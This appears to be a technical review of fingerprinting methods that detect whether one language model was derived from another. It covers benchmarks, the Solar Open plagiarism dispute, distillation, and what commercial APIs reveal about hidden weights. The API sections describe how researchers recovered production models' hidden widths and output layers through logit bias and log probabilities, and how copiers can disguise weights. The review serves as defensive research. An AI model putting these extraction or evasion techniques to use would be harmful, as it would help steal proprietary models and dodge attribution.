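| Method | What it compares | AUC | Related pairs found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradients from random noise | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| REEF | Activations | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Invariant products of weights | 0.994 | 94.3% |
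| Standard-deviation curve | Spread of the attention weights | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| MDIR | Aligned embeddings | 1.000 | 100% |

Of the 123 related pairs, HuRef missed seven and the standard-deviation curve missed one. MDIR's results would have been the same with any p-value threshold from 0.001 down to $10^{-125{,}105}$. MDIR had a perfect score, so it also recognised dot-v2.7, the lightly merged model that SELF, HuRef and REEF missed in another test.

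The gradient method is a modified version of TensorGuard. Shao and colleagues removed the parameter count from the fingerprint and changed how fingerprints are compared. The modified version scored much lower here than TensorGuard, which did well in its developers' own test, and this supports the suspicion that TensorGuard relied heavily on architecture. The modified version's accuracy was 81%, below the 85% that would come from calling every pair unrelated.

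REEF's score may be too low because of a technical problem. With Llama-2-7B as the source, its AUC was exactly 0.750. Together with its score at low false-positive rates, this implies that six of the eight Llama 2 models scored above all 57 unrelated models and the other two scored below all 57. Ordinary fine-tuning or quantisation probably wouldn't make a model less similar to its parent than every unrelated model is, so a loading or numerical error seems more likely.

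Shao and colleagues also tested four methods that compare only the models' answers. These found between 23% and 36% of the related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. TRAP, which searches for odd prompts that make the source model give a chosen answer, had the highest AUC of the four (0.712) but found the fewest related pairs at that rate. Model Equality Testing, which checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model, had a lower AUC (0.654) but found the most. AUC is therefore a poor guide when false accusations matter. In a test on four models, TRAP took nearly 11,000 seconds, while REEF and the standard-deviation curve each took less than 50.

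The answer-based methods generally did worse when the source was a base model rather than a chat model. TRAP's AUC, for example, was 0.545 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.839 for the chat version. Shao and colleagues think this is because a model that has not learned to follow instructions answers less predictably.

The white-box methods rank differently depending on the test. The standard-deviation curve identified 99% of related pairs here but only 75% in the AWM paper's test, which included pruned and upcycled models. Results also vary between implementations on the same benchmark. On LeaFBench, HuRef identified 94.3% of related pairs when Shao and colleagues ran it and 88.8% when Zhang and colleagues did.

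### What the benchmark leaves out

Zhang and Goldstein say that LeaFBench has no pruned or enlarged models, no very small or very large ones, none that aren't transformers, and none with rewritten weights. One of its two kinds of adversarial variant rephrases the user's question and the other adds noise to the model's output scores, so neither tests a weight fingerprint.

LeaFBench also compares finished base models with models that people later made from them, so it does not test whether a fingerprint survives the original training. Fingerprints can therefore score above 99% on it even if Tong and colleagues, who introduced SeedPrints, are right that existing fingerprints become unreliable during large-scale pretraining. They ask whether a fingerprint can follow a model from its random starting weights onwards. A standard-deviation curve may change completely early in pretraining, as the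 weights develop structure, and then hardly change during fine-tuning. It would then do well on LeaFBench but fail to link a model to its own early checkpoints.

This limitation rarely matters when someone copies a published model, because developers usually publish their models only after pretraining. It matters more if an insider takes an early checkpoint, or if a developer needs to show that a finished model was trained from particular random starting weights. MDIR is a partial exception, since it matched small models that shared only their starting weights.

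Tong and colleagues also say that earlier methods can fail when later training uses a different kind of text, but the evidence is mixed. On LeaFBench, HuRef ranked every model derived from Qwen2.5-7B above every unrelated model, including versions for code and mathematics. In the test of AWM, HuRef scored Qwen2.5-7B and its coding version barely higher than an average unrelated pair. The results may differ because HuRef needs adapting for Qwen2.5, in which several query heads share each key head, and the two teams may have done this differently.

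### False matches in a large search

A 1% false-positive rate is low for a single comparison but produces many false matches in a large search. Suppose an examiner compares a suspicious model with 1,000 unrelated models and its one true parent. The test will produce about ten false matches on average, and probably the true one as well. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false matches is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%.

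How much a match means therefore depends on how likely the relationship was beforehand. If $\pi$ is that prior probability, $t$ the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$P(\text{related}\mid\text{match})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

With $t=0.992$ and $f=0.01$, each match in the search has about a 9% chance of being the parent. If the examiner already had other evidence pointing to one particular model and put the probability of a relationship at 50%, the same match would raise it to 99%.

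In practice, errors are correlated, because a test that confuses two base models will probably confuse their descendants too. A search might therefore produce no false matches or several hundred, depending on which model families the catalogue contains. For the same reason, many matches from one family should not count as separate pieces of evidence.

Some methods have error rates above 1%. At a threshold of 0.9, the gate-matrix fingerprint wrongly flagged four of 90 unrelated pairs, or about 44 false matches per 1,000 candidates. Four errors are too few to measure the rate precisely, so the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to 110. The method's developers, He and colleagues, list accidental matches in large registries as a problem that needs further study.

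A test needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 20,000 to keep the expected number of false matches in 1,000 comparisons at 0.05. Showing by experiment, with 95% confidence, that a test meets this rate would require about 60,000 independent pairs of unrelated models without a false match. LeaFBench has 722 unrelated pairs, and they are not independent. It is more practical for an examiner to narrow the list with a fast similarity score, then apply a test with a calculated p-value, such as MDIR, to the few remaining candidates.

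### The Solar Open dispute

On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, the head of Sionic AI, wrote on LinkedIn that the Korean company Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He based the accusation on a similarity that unrelated models also share. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' normalisation weights.

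The accusation was serious because Upstage was one of five teams in a government programme for models trained from scratch. KoreaTechDesk reports that the science ministry judges whether a model meets that standard by evidence such as random starting weights and a complete training record, and that a model reusing pretrained weights does not qualify.

Upstage livestreamed a public session in Seoul the next day. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs, saved checkpoints and loss curves that started high and gradually fell, as they should in a model trained from random weights. Kim also said normalisation weights would look similar in any pair of language models.

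Sionic AI later confirmed this in its own review, Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The original analysis had used cosine similarity. Normalisation weights usually start at 1 and stay mostly positive, so the vectors point in roughly the same direction whatever the models have learned. Here are two invented vectors of this kind:

$$a=(0.9,\,1.1,\,0.9,\,1.1),\qquad b=(0.9,\,0.9,\,1.1,\,1.1).$$

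Their cosine similarity is 4.00/4.04, or 0.99. Pearson correlation first subtracts each vector's average, leaving deviations of (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The products of the paired deviations sum to 0, so the correlation is 0. In general, if two unrelated vectors have positive averages and their values vary by a fraction $c$ of the average, the expected cosine is about $1/(1+c^2)$. Even with $c=0.2$, this is 0.96.

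Sionic AI recalculated the similarity both ways and added two other models for comparison. INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, while Microsoft developed Phi-3.5-MoE independently. The table gives the values for the layer where each pair's cosine similarity is highest:

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |
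| Solar Open and Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

Across all layers, the correlation between Solar Open and GLM stayed between −0.05 and 0.05. The vectors have 4,096 values each, so chance would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.016. Matching layers were hardly more similar than mismatched ones, with an average cosine of 0.950 against 0.940. If Upstage had fine-tuned GLM, layer 10 of Solar Open should have resembled layer 10 of GLM much more than layer 30 of GLM.

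Sionic AI also ruled out frozen weights as the reason for INTELLECT-3's perfect match. Fine-tuning had changed over 90% of these weights in the earliest layers, though by very small amounts.

The near-zero correlation removes the evidence for the accusation, but it doesn't prove that Upstage trained the model independently. Reordering a copied model's coordinates would also lower the correlation without changing the model's answers. Sionic AI accepts that normalisation weights alone cannot show whether a model was copied, and recommends methods such as HuRef and REEF. Upstage's training records are more direct evidence of how it made the model.

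One of Upstage's other arguments was weak. Digital Today reports that Kim said the disputed weights made up only 0.0004% of the model and that the other 99.9996% was therefore completely different. That doesn't follow, because Ko's comparison had not examined the other weights, and the normalisation weights of a copied model would make up just as small a share.

Ko apologised on 3 January, saying the claim had seemed too important to the country to wait for further checks. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*, also describes the dispute as ending with an apology and technical verification. Upstage remained in the government programme and was one of four companies to release new models for it in July, according to SemiAnalysis. Checking one unrelated model, such as Phi, before making the accusation would have shown that 0.99 was not unusual.

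### Disguised copies

A copier might try to hide the origin of a model by adding random noise to its weights. Zhang and Goldstein tested this on the embedding matrices of two models. The results for Llama-3.2-3B include its score on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%:

| Noise, relative to the size of the weights | MDIR trace, as a share of the maximum | Cosine similarity with the original | MMLU score |
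|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.000 | 54.1% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.995 | 53.7% |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 0.958 | 51.3% |
| 1 | 99.2% | 0.707 | 26.0% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 0.316 | 24.9% |

Once the noise was as large as the weights, the model did no better than guessing, but MDIR's match was still almost perfect. The same happened with the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, whose MMLU score fell from 50.4% to 27.1% while its trace was still 99.8% of the maximum.

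Noise affects MDIR less than cosine similarity because MDIR combines evidence from the whole vocabulary. Adding noise $k$ times as large as the weights lowers their cosine similarity with the originals to about $1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$, which gives the 0.707 and 0.316 in the table. MDIR multiplies two embedding matrices, which adds up contributions from more than 100,000 tokens. The shared pattern grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the random noise partly cancels and grows only with the square root of that number. The noise doesn't cancel this way when the model processes a sentence, because the model uses only the few noisy rows for that sentence's tokens.

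Random noise is easy to defeat as a disguise because it damages the model without targeting the fingerprint. A copier who knows how a method works can hide the copy better, as the targeted changes to the gate matrices showed. Rewriting the weights in an exactly equivalent form does not reduce the model's quality at all, and Zhang and Goldstein think some combinations of these rewritings could escape even MDIR.

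Fingerprints based on answers are also easy to evade. Shao and colleagues cite research in which attackers bypassed several of these fingerprints with little loss of quality, and another study in which a second model paraphrased the answers to hide which model wrote them.

Because of such disguises, a failure to match is weaker evidence than a match. The true-positive rates on LeaFBench come from models whose makers weren't hiding anything, so they don't measure how often a test would miss a disguised copy. Using several methods that depend on different parts of the model makes evasion harder, since a change that hides the attention weights may leave the embeddings or feed-forward neurons recognisable.

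### Distilled models

Weight fingerprints fail to detect distillation even when nobody has tried to hide it. Training adjusts the student's own starting weights to make the teacher's answers more likely, without using the teacher's weights in the calculation.

The order of the teacher's neurons doesn't affect its answers, so the student's weights contain no information about that order. MDIR and the tests based on shuffled neurons depend on this information. Curves and spectra don't depend on neuron order, so a teacher and student could resemble each other slightly in those, but so can unrelated models that learned from similar text.

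DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training a Qwen model on R1's answers. The gate-matrix fingerprint gave it a similarity of 0.985 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and this match correctly identifies the family that supplied its starting weights. The score is not evidence that the model learned from R1, because it would probably have been about the same if a different model had written the answers.

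LeaFBench uses the same rule, listing DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as a descendant of Qwen2.5-14B. HuRef and the standard-deviation curve both have an AUC of 1.000 for the benchmark's seven distilled models, but this shows only that they recognise the student's base model after distillation. Another of the seven is a Mistral model that, according to its name, was distilled from a Qwen model previously distilled from R1. A weight fingerprint would link it to Mistral but would not reveal the Qwen teacher or R1.

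Identifying the base is still useful to someone checking a licence or looking for an inherited flaw, but it can mislead anyone trying to find out whose model was the teacher. If the student started from new random weights, a weight test should find no related model. The developer could then truthfully say that it had not reused any weights, even if every training example came from a competitor's model. To exclude such models, a government programme would have to inspect the training data as well as the weights.

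A weight test may still match a student to its teacher if the developer prunes the teacher and uses what remains as the student's starting weights, or trains the student block by block, as in the experiment with Vicuna.

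## What a commercial API reveals about the weights

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models secret and offer the models through an API, a programming interface that accepts prompts and returns replies. Outsiders therefore can't compute a spectrum or align an embedding matrix. But some APIs return token probabilities as well as replies, and these contain information about the model's last layer.

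### What fingerprints need and what companies return

The methods described so far need very different amounts of access:

| What the method compares | Examples | What the examiner must obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Standard-deviation curve, HuRef, SELF, MDIR | The weight matrices |
| Internal activity | REEF, AttnDiff, TrFP | Activations or attention patterns for chosen prompts |
| Complete scores | VAIL's logit method, SeedPrints | A score for every token in the vocabulary |
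| Likely next tokens | Overlap between two models' lists | The top 5 to 20 tokens at a given point |
| Answers | TRAP, Model Equality Testing | Text |

Commercial APIs always return text, and a few of them also return short lists of likely tokens. The lists usually come with log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the tokens' probabilities, so that −0.69 means about 50%. This is what OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation offered in late 2026:

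| Model | Log probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Claude, through its OpenAI-compatible interface | None |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to stop requesting log probabilities unless they have turned off reasoning, the working a model does before it answers. Developers can't turn it off in Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface for programs written for OpenAI's models. The interface accepts requests for log probabilities but ignores them, and it also ignores logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens.

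Even when an API returns log probabilities, it returns only a few per token. In a developer forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user reports getting 20 candidates per token from GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. Others got server errors when they asked for more than one. Twenty candidates are 0.02% of a 100,000-token vocabulary.

### Why text does not determine the weights

Even unlimited questions could not reveal a model's weights or their standard-deviation curve, because the rewritings described earlier change both and leave every answer the same. The rewritings don't change invariants such as the singular values of $W_QW_K^\top$, but each answer depends on dozens of layers, and there is no known way to work out one layer's contribution from the text.

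Sampling hides a lot of information too. A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so an examiner has to repeat a prompt many times to estimate them. Measuring a probability of 1% with a typical error of a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 repetitions, and measuring a probability of one in a million that precisely takes about 100 million. OpenAI's GPT-6 models also don't accept temperature or top-p, the usual settings for controlling this randomness, when reasoning is on.

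An examiner also doesn't see everything that influenced the answer. The operator may have added a system prompt, and the model may have written pages of reasoning first. According to OpenAI's API reference, customers can request a copy of the reasoning, but it is encrypted, so they can't read it. A filter may then cut the answer short, which OpenAI lists as one reason a response can be incomplete.

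A model's name may not identify the weights that produced an answer. OpenAI documents that it routes requests for "gpt-5.6" to "gpt-5.6-sol". This redirection is disclosed and harmless, but customers could not directly see an undisclosed one.

### The space of possible logits

Complete token scores, or logits, reveal much more than text because the last layer computes them from a much shorter vector. The logits are $z=Wh$, where $W$ is the output matrix and $h$ is the final vector, whose length is the model's hidden width, $d$. Llama-2-7B, for example, computes logits for its 32,000 tokens from a vector of 4,096 numbers.

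Here is an invented model with three tokens and a hidden width of two:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad z=Wh=(h_1,\;h_2,\;h_1+h_2).$$

The third logit is always the sum of the other two:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.2, 0.8) | (1.2, 0.8, 2.0) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 2) |
| 3 | (−1.6, 0.6) | (−1.6, 0.6, −1.0) |

On a three-dimensional graph, every output of this model would lie on one plane. The third output is 0.75 times the first minus 1.25 times the second, and any other output is also a combination of those two. Someone who saw only the logits could therefore work out that the hidden width is two. In a real model, the number of independent outputs stops growing at $d$.

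The plane also helps identify the model. Suppose another model has the same first two rows but (1, −1) as its third, so its third logit is the first minus the second. It could never produce (1.2, 0.8, 2.0), because its third logit would have to be 0.4. The two planes meet only along a line, so an output of one model will almost never lie on the other's plane.

APIs return log probabilities instead of logits. A log probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token but differs from prompt to prompt. This unknown constant adds one dimension to the space. In the three-token example, the extra dimension expands the plane to fill the whole graph, so the constraint disappears. For Llama-2-7B, the space grows only from 4,096 to 4,097 dimensions out of 32,000.

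Knowing the space is not the same as knowing $W$. For any invertible matrix $G$,

$$Wh=(WG)(G^{-1}h),$$

so the logits fit $WG$ just as well as $W$. For example, a model with rows (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 2) has exactly the same plane as the first model. With a hidden width of 4,096, $G$ has about 17 million numbers. The space therefore fixes about 114 million of the 131 million numbers needed to write down Llama-2-7B's output matrix.

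### What researchers learned in 2024

In March 2024, two groups showed that this worked on commercial models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of finding the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
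| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The typical error in a recovered weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in tests on open models. These errors are for the best choice of $G$, which the researchers could find only by comparing their result with the true weights, so an outsider would not have known it.

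Real outputs contain rounding errors, so none is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore arranged many outputs in a matrix and looked for a sharp drop in its singular values. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden width of 768, it came at 757 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

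The other group, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and found a drop between 4,600 and 4,650 (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024). They still guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and corrupted outputs could have inflated the estimate. About 500 corrupted outputs would be enough to explain the difference.

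This guess is weaker than the measurement behind it, because widths are not always powers of two. OpenAI's own babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and two of Meta's LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. The inference that gpt-3.5-turbo has about 7 billion active parameters is weaker still, because it assumes both the guessed width and a typical number of layers.

Both groups used two API features, logit bias and log probabilities for the most likely tokens, which together let them recover scores for the whole vocabulary. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make such attacks harder or more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues argued that companies should consider leaving the information available, because customers could use it to check which model they were getting.

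For that purpose, the space of logits has an advantage over text because a hidden system prompt changes $h$ but not $W$, so the outputs change and the space stays the same. If a company sold access to an unmodified open model under its own name, an auditor with complete scores could expose this regardless of the system prompt. If both the outputs and the space changed, the company had probably retrained the output matrix.

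However, even light training can make the test fail. Finlayson and colleagues found that an output from one checkpoint of Pythia-70M fitted only that checkpoint's space and none of the others they compared, including those saved immediately before and after. Unlike a weight fingerprint, this signature identifies only one exact version of the output layer.

### The ellipse inside the space

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) explains that a model's outputs all lie on an ellipsoid in this space, the equivalent of an ellipse in higher dimensions. The normalisation layer just before the output matrix gives every vector the same length, which places the vectors on a sphere. The learned weights that follow stretch this sphere into an ellipsoid.

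In the three-token model, suppose that normalisation gives a vector $(x_1,x_2)$ of length 1 and that the learned normalisation weights are 2 and 1. The hidden vector is then $(2x_1,x_2)$, and the first two logits always satisfy

$$\left(\frac{z_1}{2}\right)^2+z_2^2=1.$$

All three outputs in the example pass this test. For the first, $0.6^2+0.8^2=1$. The invented output (2, 1, 3) lies on the plane but fails the test, because $1^2+1^2=2$. Someone who had worked out only the plane could therefore fake outputs that look right until an examiner checks them against the ellipse.

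Finlayson and colleagues tested this on four open models: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They first moved each model's outputs into the other models' spaces, so that only the ellipse could distinguish the models. The true source was always the closest by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished OLMo 2 from its own second-to-last checkpoint.

Checking an output is cheap for anyone who has the last layer's weights. Working out the ellipse from outputs alone is much harder, because it takes about $d^2/2$ outputs instead of $d$. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting them would have cost:

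| Model | Hidden width | Outputs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | At most 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama-3-70B, at GPT-4 Turbo's price | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The computation needed to fit the ellipse is an even greater obstacle. Its running time grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width makes it 64 times longer. At a width of 8,192, it would take about a billion times longer than at 256, the largest width that Finlayson and colleagues timed. They estimate thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters, though they warn against taking this literally. In practice, they recovered an ellipse accurately for a model with one million parameters and a width of 64.

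This difficulty makes the ellipse useful as a secret key. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a company could give its ellipse to a trusted third party, who could later confirm whether the company's model had produced a disputed output. However, someone could splice genuine outputs together into a sequence the model never wrote. To defend against this, the researchers suggest keeping a database of all outputs or checking whether each output fits the text before it.

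The protection is also weaker than that of ordinary cryptography, because a faster way to fit or fake the ellipse may exist. Any change to the last layer's weights, or to the scores after the model has calculated them, destroys the signature.

The main practical problem is access to log probabilities. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering them, and only for a handful of models. OpenAI may not have been the only one, since another group also obtained some from Google's Gemini 2.0. Either way, 20 log probabilities per token are far too few to check an ellipse with thousands of dimensions.

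### Rankings without probabilities

A company could withhold the probabilities and still reveal the order of the tokens from most to least likely. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) show in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that a long enough ranking also identifies a model, because a model with a narrow hidden vector can't produce every order. With four tokens and a hidden width of two, a model can normally produce only 12 of the 24 possible orders, and with seven tokens and a width of three, only 352 of 5,040.

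A model with a vocabulary of realistic size can produce such a tiny fraction of all possible token rankings that two models are extremely unlikely to have one in common. When Finlayson and colleagues took 100 full rankings from a Pythia-70M checkpoint, no other model they tested could have produced any of them. Even a checkpoint one training step away could not have produced them, although none of its weights differed by more than about 0.0001.

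Shorter rankings are less distinctive. For a ranking from the open model Olmo 3 8B, it took the top 2,481 tokens to rule out the model's own instruction-tuned version. This is over a hundred times the 20 tokens that the forum user got from OpenAI.

The length needed also depends on how similar the models are. In matching the Pythia rankings, a random output matrix failed within the first 100 tokens, while a model of the same design trained on similar data typically failed at around 370. The final checkpoint of the original training run took longer to fail. A test for derived models could perhaps use such differences, but it would have to separate them from the effect of similar data.

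Rankings are much harder to forge than ellipses. Finding an output matrix that can produce a given set of rankings is at least NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast general method. This describes the worst case, and Finlayson and colleagues point out that the average difficulty is unknown. In their small experiment with 128 tokens and a width of 64, attempts to match more than 50 rankings generally failed.

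Complete rankings still reveal an approximation of the last layer. If two tokens tend to rise and fall together in the rankings across many prompts, their rows in the output matrix probably point in similar directions. Finlayson and colleagues used this to recover a rough version of Pythia-70M's output space, though it was far too inaccurate to reproduce the model's rankings.

For that model, they estimate that an API could return between about 370 and 16,000 tokens in ranked order, enough to identify the model without exposing its output matrix. They also warn that an API can reveal rankings without returning them. A feature for banning chosen tokens does this, and Carlini and colleagues had suggested that feature as a safer replacement for logit bias.

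### How much of a weight fingerprint this recovers

None of these results gives an examiner the matrices that most weight fingerprints use. In Llama-2-7B, the output matrix contains about 2% of the weights and the attention projection matrices contain about 32%. The output space, ellipse and possible rankings do not depend on the attention matrices. Those matrices help determine where in the space each output falls, but Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go beyond the last layer because the earlier layers are not linear.

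The recovered output matrix is of limited use for MDIR and AWM, because they match individual coordinates and the unknown matrix $G$ mixes all the coordinates together. Fitting the ellipse would narrow $G$ down to a rotation, but an unknown rotation still hides the permutation that MDIR is meant to find.

An examiner could use the ellipse to calculate the angles between tokens' rows, since rotation doesn't change those angles. Cisco's tool compares such angles in the embedding matrix. But tokens with similar uses may have similar rows in any well-trained model, so a match would be weak evidence of copying.

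The hidden width alone can sometimes rule out a suspected relationship between two models. Fine-tuning doesn't change it, so a model with a width of 5,120 can't be an ordinary fine-tune of one with 4,096, although one could still have been made from the other by pruning or upcycling. A shared width doesn't show that two models are related, because many unrelated models have the same width.

### What a few token probabilities show

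A short list of log probabilities can reveal the numerical precision at which an operator runs a model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, use the fact that computers store numbers with limited precision. Suppose a computer could store logits only as multiples of 0.25, and an API returned log probabilities of −0.30, −1.05 and −2.80. Adding 0.30 to each gives 0, −0.75 and −2.50, which are all multiples of 0.25. If the logits had been stored more finely, usually no single number could be added to all three to give multiples of 0.25.

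The method distinguishes four common number formats using 20 values from one request. It showed that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. The format depends on the operator's software, so two unrelated models might share it.

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, August 2026) tries to find related models from their most likely tokens. It gives each model 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of France is", and lists the most likely next tokens. The similarity of two lists is the number of tokens they share divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists. Two top-five lists that share three tokens contain seven distinct tokens, so their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43.

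The method can also read predictions from a model's inner layers, but it worked best on the final output. On 32 open models, the AUC was 0.90 with the final output and still 0.87 with only the top five tokens. These figures are weak evidence of how well the method detects copying, because they measure how well it identifies models from the same group. Most matching pairs are models of different sizes from one developer. DeepSeek's distilled models are in groups of their own, so pairing one with the Qwen or Llama model that supplied its weights counts as a mismatch.

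The average scores show the problem more directly. These come from a layer close to the output, after subtracting the overlap that common tokens produce even between unrelated prompts:

| Relationship | Number of pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.35 |
| Derived model and its base | 3 | 0.33 |
| Same group, mostly different sizes | 36 | 0.28 |
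| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.17 |

Models that share only their training data score as high as models that share weights. The first row compares Pythia models of different sizes, but the pattern also held across organisations and designs. RWKV, which is not a transformer, was trained on the same text as Pythia. The two scored 0.43 when compared on their final outputs, while unrelated models scored 0.15. MDIR, by contrast, did not match small models that shared only their data.

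TokenPrint is more useful for narrowing a search. For each of five DeepSeek distilled models, Wu and colleagues ranked 33 candidates by similarity. The true base was always in the top two but came first only once. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.58 and the true base 0.57. An examiner could use such a ranking to decide which company to ask for weights.

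These tests used open models that simply continued the text. A chat API adds its own formatting to the prompt, which can change the most likely next tokens, so an examiner would have to run the open candidate models with the same formatting. Among OpenAI's GPT-6 models, the method could work only on those that let customers turn reasoning off. It could not work on GPT-6 Astra, which returns no candidate tokens.

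## Checking a model whose weights stay secret

Many products run on an unnamed model whose weights outsiders can't read. Tests on the model's answers can show that a service has swapped one model for another, but they can't reliably show whose weights a model started from. Establishing that requires someone to examine the weights, or the operator to prove something about them without releasing them.

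### Products that do not name their model

In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that such models are already widely used and that much of this use is hard to track, since companies can rename a model without disclosing its origin.

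Payments don't reveal these models either. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

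The committees also questioned Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Cursor's March 2026 announcement of its Composer 2 model did not mention that the company had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that a developer called Fynn discovered this within hours by sending Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that records requests as they pass. The requests contained a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor confirmed the connection within hours, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5, with 1.04 trillion parameters, as the base model. The later Composer 2.5 has the same base, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

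Outsiders found this out from a label, not a fingerprint. Cursor could easily have changed the label, and it soon blocked this way of reading it. Without the label or Cursor's confirmation, outsiders would have had only Composer 2's answers to study. Moonshot said Cursor had access to the model through an authorised commercial partnership, so Cursor's silence did not mean that it had taken the model without permission.

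Some resellers name a model but may deliver a different one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models, and found their addresses in the code of 187 research papers. They audited 24 model offerings from three of the services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test based on the models' answers, and three more differed substantially from the official models. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers.

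Zhang and colleagues warn that a fingerprint match of this kind supports an identification but does not prove it. They chose the three services partly for their popularity, so the 46% failure rate may not apply to the other 14.

### What the answers can show

Classifiers trained to recognise which model wrote a text work well when the models are very different. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, cite an accuracy of about 98% for telling different models apart and about 80% for telling larger from smaller models of the same series. When they tried to tell each of four models from its own 8-bit quantised copy, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance.

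Mixing models also hides a substitution. Cai and colleagues applied Model Equality Testing, which compares two sets of answers, to a service that used a quantised copy for 20% of its requests. The test detected the substitution no more often than it would have raised a false alarm. Comparing exact wording doesn't work either. In a test with 100 prompts, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those of the same open models run locally, even with random sampling turned off. Differences in hardware and software can change one word, which can then change every later word.

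Asking a model for its name is even less reliable. An operator can use the system prompt to tell it to give any name, and models also give wrong names without such instructions. In one experiment, a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

All these tests measure resemblance, which is weak evidence that one model was derived from another. Unrelated models can write similar text, as they did with the river metaphors, and further training can change a derived model's style.

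### When the model changes in mid-conversation

A reseller can also use the genuine model for the start of a conversation and a cheaper one for the rest. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) shows that this makes the substitute harder to recognise, because it imitates the style of the genuine model's earlier replies.

Switching partway through a conversation also saves the reseller a lot of money. A customer's program resends the whole conversation with each new message, so later turns cost more. In the experiment's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the input tokens, and switching after the fourth turn cut the bill by 52% to 61%.

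The table shows how often a classifier recognised that a reply had not come from the genuine model:

| Genuine model | Substitute | Substitute wrote every reply | Substitute took over after turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% |
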